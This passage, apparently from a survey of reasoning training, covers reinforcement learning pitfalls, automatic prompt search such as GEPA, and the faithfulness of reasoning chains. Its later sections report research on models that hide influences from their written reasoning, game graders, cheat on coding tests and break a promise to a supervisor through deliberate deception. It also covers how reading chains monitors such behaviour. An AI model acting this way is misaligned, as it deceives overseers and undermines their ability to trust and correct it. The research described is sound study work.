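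Fan and colleagues took training data with tags marking each stage of the reasoning and replaced the tags with random words. The tuned model then solved 17 and 13 problems in the two competitions, compared with 15 and 16 for the original tags. With special tokens alone, it solved 8 and 13. They conclude that the model needs a clear boundary between parts of its output, but that the boundary's wording doesn't matter. With 30 problems per test, only the score of 8 clearly differs from the others.

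### What goes wrong in the training

Writing prompts by hand was slow and unpredictable, and so is reinforcement learning. Verma's book is organised around training runs that broke and starts with a list of symptoms.

One common symptom is a reward that stays at zero, which may be because the model never solves the task or because the program is failing to read the answers. Every rollout in a group then has the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. Verma recommends trying supervised fine-tuning first, then giving partial credit for nearly right answers if the reward still doesn't rise.

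Another symptom is a reward that rises while accuracy falls, as it did for 1,302 steps in one of Verma's runs. A model can earn reward for something that accompanies correct answers but doesn't guarantee them, such as making the expected number of searches. Verma's remedy is to give the other rewards only when the answer is correct.

Training can also destroy the variety it depends on. As successful chains become more likely, the model's rollouts grow more alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare within a group. Verma's search agent, a model that answers questions by looking things up, lost its variety within about 30 steps in one run. Attempts to restore it then made the model's output too random.

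Training agents adds another difficulty, because one model has to learn both to reason and to use tools. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, found that learning the two skills pushes the weights in different directions, and got better results by training a separate LoRA update for each skill.

Some problems come from the measurements. The ranking of Verma's models on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. Changes meant only to speed up text generation, such as storing weights with fewer bits, can also alter what the model writes and therefore what it learns from.

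A model may learn nothing from training even when the run is stable. Verma tried to train a 14-billion-weight model to fix bugs in complete software projects. The training eventually ran without collapsing, but the model didn't learn to solve the tasks. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model still writes its own attempts but a stronger model guides it token by token, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

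## Can automatic search over prompt text replace both gradients and manual prompt design?

Automatic prompt search can do much of the rewording that people now do by hand, and on some tasks it has beaten a short run of reinforcement learning. But it doesn't reliably beat a simple prompt written by a person, and its lead over reinforcement learning has not held up on mathematics. People still have to supply a way to score prompts, the example cases and a starting prompt.

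Unlike a soft prompt, a prompt found by automatic search can be read, edited and moved to another model by a person. Most search methods also need only the model's replies, so they work on closed models. Gradient descent changes numbers by tiny amounts, but there are no such small steps between words, so a search program has to propose whole words and test them.

### From word swaps to written instructions

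AutoPrompt, a 2020 program, uses gradients to choose the words of a prompt. It starts with filler words and computes the gradient of the loss for each one's embedding. Multiplying that gradient by the difference between two words' embeddings gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if one word replaced the other. The program makes this estimate for the whole vocabulary, tries the most promising swaps and keeps those that help. It therefore still needs the model's weights, and its prompts make little sense to a reader, such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" for film reviews.

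RLPrompt (2022) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts, without needing the large model's gradients. The reward depends on how well the frozen model does the task with each prompt. The resulting prompts were still mostly ungrammatical.

Automatic Prompt Engineer, from the same year, has a language model write the prompts, so they are ordinary sentences. The model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and proposes instructions that could have produced them. A program scores each instruction on other examples, keeps the best ones and can have the model write variations on them. Most later methods work in a similar way.

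### Simple manual prompts as a baseline

In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared AutoPrompt with simple manual prompts on six classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and spotting spam. They used RoBERTa-large and gave each method 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 labelled examples per class. Every method also fine-tuned the model's weights on those examples.

For each task, they tried four to six short manual prompts adapted from earlier work and kept the best. The film review prompt added "It was" and a blank after the review, which the model had to fill with "good" or "bad".

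Manual prompts were the best method in 13 of the 24 combinations of task and data size, and second best in 8 more. AutoPrompt beat them in only three. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, AutoPrompt scored 42.3% with 100 examples per class, compared with 74.1% for the manual prompt and 63.1% for fine-tuning with no prompt. A method that learns its prompt as continuous vectors did better than AutoPrompt, beating the manual prompts in eight combinations.

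Zhou and colleagues blame AutoPrompt's failures partly on its answer words, which it picks from the few training examples. A person who chooses "good" and "bad" draws on far more experience of how people talk about films. These results come from a small model, so they are weak evidence about methods in which a large model writes the instructions. But Zhou and colleagues' advice to include manual prompts in every comparison applies to newer methods too.

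### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The best-known of the newer methods is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training cases, saving everything the model writes along the way.
2. Give each result a score and a comment, such as a list of the documents that the model failed to find.
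3. Show a language model the prompt, the saved text and the comments, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write better instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three cases, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the allowed number of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

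The first step does not always pick the best prompt so far. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation case, unless another prompt is at least as good on every case and better on some. Suppose the pool has three prompts for kinship questions, tested on four stories:

| Prompt | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
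| B | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Prompt C drops out because A solves every story that C solves, and more. A is among the best on three stories and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has the lower average, but only B solves story 4, so its instructions may contain something that A lacks.

This rule raised the average score by 12.4 points on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and revising from a shortlist of the best four raised it by 5.1.

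### One revision of a prompt

PUPA, one of GEPA's test tasks, has a trusted model rewrite a user's private question so that a stronger outside model can help with it. The score combines the final answer's quality with how much personal information reached the outside model. The starting prompt only asked for a privacy-preserving request and said the outside model may help without learning private information about the user. This prompt scored 82.3 on the validation cases with GPT-4.1 mini.

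The comment on each case split the score into quality and leakage. The first rewrite on the way to the best prompt scored 91.0. It told the model to replace names, dates, places and web links with general terms, and to identify what the user wanted, such as a translation or advice, and keep that clear enough for the outside model to be useful.

A later rewrite, which scored 94.4, added instructions based on particular failures. One instruction was to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a university's own course code. On new test questions, the final prompt scored 94.5 and the starting prompt 78.6.

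### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1. They also tested MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that writes 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of solved examples, then uses the scores of past combinations to decide which to try next.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
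|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (private questions) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
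| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average. The abstract of the first version gave a lead of 10% on four tasks, and the first four rows of the table also average a 10-point lead. The average fell because of the two mathematics tasks, where GRPO won by 6 points on AIME 2025 and GEPA won by less than one point on LiveBench-Math. Those tasks depend most on long reasoning chains, though 6 points on AIME 2025 is only about two problems.

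GEPA's 12-point lead over MIPROv2 on AIME 2025 is also less impressive than it sounds, because Qwen did worse with MIPROv2's prompt than with the starting prompt. GEPA beat the starting prompt by less than 5 points.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. No one could have known at that point that the search would find nothing better, and the full search took 3,593 rollouts, about a seventh as many as GRPO. Across all six tasks, GEPA still used only about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. In VentureBeat's *GEPA optimizes LLMs without costly reinforcement learning*, Agrawal said that optimising one question-answering system took about 3 hours with GEPA and 24 with GRPO.

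The GRPO runs were short, with 24,000 rollouts each (500 steps of 48). Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands, and R1-Zero took about 5.3 million. GRPO barely improved Qwen on HotpotQA and made it slightly worse on IFBench, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done much better. The comparison therefore shows that GEPA is better when rollouts are scarce, but doesn't establish that it beats reinforcement learning in general.

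Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA at rank 16, but that probably didn't hold GRPO back much. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, and Agrawal and colleagues saw a similar gap between prompt search and GRPO when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

GEPA also received more information from each rollout. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where its lead was largest, its written feedback listed the documents the model still had to find, while GRPO received only a number. The comparison mixes the effect of searching over text with that of richer feedback. The extra feedback is a fair advantage in many real tasks, because a compiler's error message or a grader's remark is available anyway and GRPO can't use it.

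Prompt search and training can also work together. The 2026 paper *Learning, Fast and Slow* alternated between the two on a hard version of HoVer and reports 22.9% accuracy after 300 training steps. Searching for a prompt first and then training with it fixed gave 18.7%, and a much larger initial search gave 18.5%, no better than training alone. The jointly trained weights scored 21.2% with their own prompt but 17.9% with one optimised for the original model.

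### GEPA against a prompt written by a person

Agrawal and colleagues started from minimal prompts and did not compare GEPA with a carefully written prompt. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on two recent open models that reason before they answer. Its HotpotQA scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

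| Test | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

GEPA beat the hand-written prompt on mathematics by 3.6 points with both models. On HotpotQA, a one-line prompt did as well as any other, and GEPA returned it unchanged for Qwen. By contrast, the gain on HotpotQA was 20 points in the original experiments. These models are newer and larger than the original ones, and they received the relevant articles along with some irrelevant ones, so they didn't need instructions on how to search.

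Giummarra and colleagues then looked at why DeepSeek's mathematics score rose. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 wrong answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, its answer had been mathematically right but in a form the checker rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty reasoning. Qwen gained more, with 22 answers fixed and 3 made wrong, but they did not audit those answers the same way.

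Format also explains a result from Agrawal and colleagues, who ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail without changing the task. The worst prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and reworded the format instruction. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, because most replies ended with the placeholder for the answer instead of an answer. So wording can badly affect even a recent reasoning model's score, though the model may still have solved the problems correctly.

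### Overfitting to the validation cases

A prompt search tries many prompts on the same validation cases and keeps the winner, which may have won by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce with

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where k is the number of prompts tried, n is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between two prompts' scores. In their DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, GEPA tried 9 prompts on 100 questions and σ was 0.181. The best of nine equally good prompts would then look about 3.8 points better than the starting one. The actual gain was 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions. On mathematics, luck would account for about 3.4 points, the gain was 6.0, and it held up.

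They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice that goes before every question. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the validation score rose by 15.6 points, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2.

Other studies also found that gains shrank on new tasks, though by less. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on new test questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested GEPA on a model that researches topics and cites sources. The score rose by 0.202 (from 0.672 to 0.874) on 24 validation tasks, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics.

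In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on new questions, well below the starting prompt's 62.4%. A fixed prompt for step-by-step reasoning, which required no search, scored 70.0% and beat every optimiser tested that revises prompts by reflecting on failures.

More validation cases reduce the effect of luck on which prompt the search selects, but each case requires another rollout for every prompt tested. With too few rollouts, the search may not find a better prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 model calls returned the starting prompt unchanged, compared with 5% of runs limited to 1,000 calls.

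### Turning reasoning chains into advice

GEPA rewrites prompts based on a model's guess about why an attempt failed. Two methods from 2026 give the model that writes the new prompt something to compare the failure with.

*ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) has the model try each question up to three times, adding feedback after each failure. On the paper's four benchmarks, retries corrected 20% to 37% of failed first attempts. When a retry succeeds, another model compares its reasoning chain with the failed one and turns the difference into a rule. The rules go into a small decision tree, so each question gets only those that apply to it.

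ContraPrompt beat GEPA by 8.3 points on HotpotQA, 7.1 on graduate-level science questions, 2.2 on questions about European data protection law and 0.7 on a broad set of puzzles. When the model was given only the final answers, without the reasoning chains, scores fell by about 16% (relative). Some of the rules concern format, such as leaving out "The answer is" because the score penalises extra words. The feedback on a retry also makes the two attempts harder to compare, since the second had a hint that the first lacked. Rishav and colleagues work for a company, Vizops AI, and I know of no outside test of their method.

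Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, aimed to get some of the benefit of a long reasoning chain without generating one each time. They gave four small models programming problems with reasoning mode on and off, and collected the cases where reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. A larger model read both replies and the reasoning chain and explained the difference, and another model condensed the explanations into a few sentences of advice.

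In one problem, a Python function checks whether an empty string is less than zero, which Python can't do. With reasoning mode off, the model missed the error. Given the advice to trace the program step by step and check the types of the values first, it answered correctly with reasoning mode still off. Its reply took 246 tokens, compared with 312 in reasoning mode, so the model was still reasoning, but more briefly and in the reply itself.

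The advice raised accuracy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 points on average over all 16. GEPA's prompts were equally accurate on average, but they added 701 tokens to each request, compared with 56 for the advice. The advice couldn't replace full reasoning for the two Qwen models, which scored 16.8 points higher with full reasoning than with the advice alone. The two Gemma models scored only 1.3 points higher with full reasoning.

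### Moving a prompt to another model

Optimised prompts usually keep part of their benefit on another model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Faisal and colleagues ran 228 such tests between four models. A model gained 3.5 points on average from advice based on its own mistakes and 1.3 from advice based on another model's. The transferred advice helped with writing code and predicting errors, but slightly lowered average scores on two other tasks.

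Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, are more pessimistic. They optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried them on three other models. On formal algebra proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% with GEPA's prompt and 52.8% with a hand-written one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But every score they report is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 problems and that this gap is a single problem. The largest difference between these two prompts on the other models favoured GEPA. GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.1% of the algebra problems with GEPA's prompt and 47.2% with the hand-written one.

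### What people still supply

Someone has to choose the score, and the search will favor any edit that raises it. SkillOpt's harmful edit for DeepSeek on HotpotQA was an instruction to include qualifying phrases, so the model would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". A reader would accept either answer, but the extra words lower the score. The edit had passed because it raised the validation score by 0.8 points. GEPA also needs code that produces useful comments, and a person has to decide what they contain.

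People usually supply the example cases too. Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training and 300 validation questions for HotpotQA, all with known answers. That is few for fine-tuning, but far more than a few-shot prompt needs.

Automatic search has less room to improve a prompt that is already good. In a pilot run, Giummarra and colleagues started both optimisers from a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, and neither improved it after about ten hours. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA could not improve a starting prompt that already did nearly as well as possible on a mathematics competition, and the researchers used a slightly better prompt they had written by hand.

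## Does shaping the written reasoning shape the reasoning that produces the answer?

Shaping the written reasoning only partly shapes the reasoning that produces the answer. Researchers have judged the methods described so far mainly by the answers they produce. A method can improve the answers, or make the written steps look right, without making those steps the cause of the answers. Tests that alter a reasoning chain show that the answer often depends on it, but how much it depends varies widely between tasks and models. Models also leave out of their written reasoning influences that clearly changed their answers.

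Suppose a model guesses kinship answers by counting sentences and then adds a proof that fits. Wherever the shortcut worked, the proofs would look perfect, and a reader could not tell from them that the model would fail on the next family. A user who needs only correct answers can judge reliability by testing them, but one who reads the steps to catch mistakes, or to predict how the model will handle a new case, also needs the steps to be faithful, meaning that they are the ones that produced the answer. The small kinship models of 2020 already lacked this faithfulness, since they often gave the right answer after an invalid proof, and those that skipped the proof tended to do best.

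### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) could not observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* they altered the written chain and checked whether the answer changed. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one question, 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change 24% to 20% in the chain and let the original model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the right figure, so the model was relying on the written chain.

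They also cut chains short and asked for an answer straight away. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for this test. For an answer a to a question q, with a chain of steps r₁ to rₙ, the importance of everything from step i onwards is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% with the whole chain and 30% with only the first two steps, s₃ is 1.1, and the rest of the chain matters a lot. If the probability is already 88% after two steps, s₃ is 0.02, and the rest adds almost nothing.

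Lanham and colleagues scored each set of questions from 0, where a change to the chain never changes the answer, towards 1, where it always does:

| Questions | Score when cutting the chain | Score when adding a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
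| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On easy science, it did so less than 10% of the time, probably because the model already knew the answer. The logic questions show that a chain can change the answers without improving them. The score can't prove that a chain is faithful or unfaithful. Even when the score is low, the model might reason silently in the same way that it writes.

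Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a chain, as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA, and rewording the chain made little difference. So the model was not benefiting from the extra tokens alone or from information hidden in the exact wording.

Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of the 175-billion-weight version. Lanham and colleagues suggest that someone who needs a faithful explanation may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy questions.

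These models are now old, and reasoning models write far longer chains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for the point in a chain where the steps have the most influence on the answer, which it calls the reasoning horizon. The method corrupts one step at a time in problems the model gets right, from datasets including ProntoQA and GSM8K. According to a summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), steps beyond the horizon have less and less influence.

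### Planting a hint

Researchers can also bias a prompt towards one answer, then check whether the model mentions the bias. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning chains gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models that reason at length before answering acknowledge hints placed in their prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in other tests, some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint.

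Young ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each prompt contained one of six kinds of hint, including an appeal to the user's opinion, a visual pattern in the answers and unethically obtained information. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models least often mentioned hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). DeepSeek's newer model mentioned hints much more often than R1 had, but the tests may have differed in ways that affect the rates.

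A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer that the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found this in 72.2% of cases for consistency hints, 62.7% for unethical information and 38.7% for the user's opinion. The rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 left out the user's opinion in 80 of 82 cases. Models that reasoned briefly left out hints about as often as models that reasoned at length.

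*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The models gave the expected content over 99% of the time without the insertion and much less often with it, so the written reasoning strongly affected the output. But the models' accounts of their answers were unreliable, because they seldom mentioned the inserted reasoning as a cause. They almost never did when it was blatantly improper, and even Qwen3-235B, one of the more forthcoming models, disclosed it only 17.9% of the time.

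### Training on chains from the wrong problem

If training on reasoning chains works by teaching the steps, training on irrelevant steps should fail. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

The chains came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* visits the cell it has found with the lowest total of two numbers, the distance travelled so far and the distance that would remain if there were no walls. The chain lists each cell with those two numbers, so a program can check every line. The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models were trained on only the correct path, some on the correct chain followed by the path, and some on a chain from a different maze followed by the correct path. The table gives the share of mazes solved.

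| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct chain | Chain from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on other mazes' chains never wrote a valid chain for the maze they were given, but they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct chains. Repeating the random-wall training with different random starting weights, or with the chains shuffled differently, gave similar results. In smaller training sets that mixed correct and irrelevant chains, accuracy first fell as the share of irrelevant chains rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the chains have to be consistent in form but don't have to be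 correct.

Reinforcement learning on correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls and correct chains from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid chain fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 97% to 98%.

It isn't clear why irrelevant chains help. Rows of dots didn't help the models that Wei and Lanham tested, but nobody had trained those models on dots. A network trained on a fixed form of text may learn to use the extra positions for calculations that the words don't describe.

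The result also comes from small models trained only on mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on mazes without loops, irrelevant chains gave no advantage over training on paths alone. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, the model solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% with irrelevant chains and 99.3% with correct ones. Whenever the model trained on correct chains produced a correct path, the chain before it was valid. Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with their others, but the content of the chains clearly mattered on those mazes. They claim only that a chain can, but need not, mean what it appears to mean.

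They also caution against treating the length of a reasoning chain as a measure of effort. Across all the test mazes, the chain lengths of the model trained on mazes without loops had almost no linear correlation (0.008) with the number of steps A* needed.

### Rewarding the steps

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that most outcome reinforcement learning ignores the content of the reasoning steps. The obvious alternative is to reward each step.

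Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion weights. They started from either a five-example prompt or fine-tuning on human-written solutions, then rewarded the model in different ways. Some of these used a reward model, a second network that predicts whether the work is right. People checked the steps in solutions whose final answer was correct.

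| Start | Reward | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer gave similar accuracy to rewarding the steps, but when training started from a prompt alone, many more of the correct answers had faulty steps. Training first on human-written solutions removed most of that problem, whichever reward followed. The reward model trained only on final answers also helped, because its predictions matched the correctness of the steps better than that of the answers. The faulty-step figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would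 be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more human feedback on harder problems. OpenAI had people mark 800,000 steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4 as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model learned to predict these marks and scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose three steps had probabilities of 90%, 90% and 50% would score 40.5%.

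Choosing among many attempts at each problem, the reward model was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on these rewards, so their result shows that step labels help to pick good solutions, but not that they change how a model reasons. Neither study measured whether the steps caused the answers. Rewarding correct steps could teach a model to write better proofs while it still reaches its answers some other way.

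Current practice mainly rewards final answers and uses step rewards more cautiously. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step reward models help a model learn which parts of an attempt worked, but that the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes, which makes them risky as the main reward. Training pressure on the written reasoning can also hide a fault instead of removing it.

One response is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from the type of output that each operation declares, so they need no human labels or second network. But a check of form can't catch every false step, such as "Florence is Betty's daughter", which has the right form for a kinship step but is wrong.

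### Making the answer depend on the steps

A more direct way to get faithful steps is to build a system that can't reach the answer without them, as Tafjord and colleagues did with their one-step model. Lanham and colleagues describe a similar method, in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. They also cite evidence that splitting a question into separate smaller questions makes reasoning more faithful by their tests. They warn that a model might still choose an answer first and then write a program or a set of questions that leads to it.

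### Learning what the grader rewards

A model trained on rewards can learn to do the task, or it can learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) will accept. Both lead to the same answers as long as the grader scores answers correctly, so an ordinary test doesn't show which one the model learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a model follows its grader's preference over its users' by changing what it believes about them. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the first copy uses the grader's style 90% of the time and the second uses that same style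 20% of the time, the 70-point gap measures how far the model follows its grader. They used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a prompt that states the preferences as a test.

As a check, researchers first trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, though, it slightly favoured the grader over users for the version trained to please users.

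They then tested four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without the safety training that a released model receives. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the way it balanced other parties changed little.

In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it read instead that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%.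 Whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

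Written reasoning revealed much of this behaviour but not all of it. In tests designed to bring it out, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal numbers detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

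In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the method, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations that had mostly been verbal.

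*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a separate toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in the toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking win even if it was rare at the start. To see why variety might matter, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that suits one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward, while the habit of asking what the grader checks has 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only 100 chances and the habit still has 10,000.

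### Why people still read the chains

An incomplete chain can still be useful evidence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. A model may leave out one influence on its answer, but the steps it writes can still help produce that answer, as the altered sum about TVs did.

A motive that appears in a chain is informative, though the absence of one proves little. In one attempt, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership wanted honesty, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. Anyone reading that chain would have caught the deception. Reading many chains makes it easier to detect an influence that the model mentions only sometimes. If a model mentions an influence in 40% of its chains, the chance that ten independent chains all omit it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Reading more chains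 doesn't help if the model never mentions the influence, and the hint tests show that the rate of mention depends heavily on the kind of influence.

Valmeekam and colleagues think it is unwise to monitor safety by reading reasoning chains, and would instead have an independent checker judge the answers. Such a checker works for mazes and sums, but it is harder to use when a model breaks a promise to its supervisor, because the finished code may pass every test and the chain may be the easiest place to find out what the model did and why.
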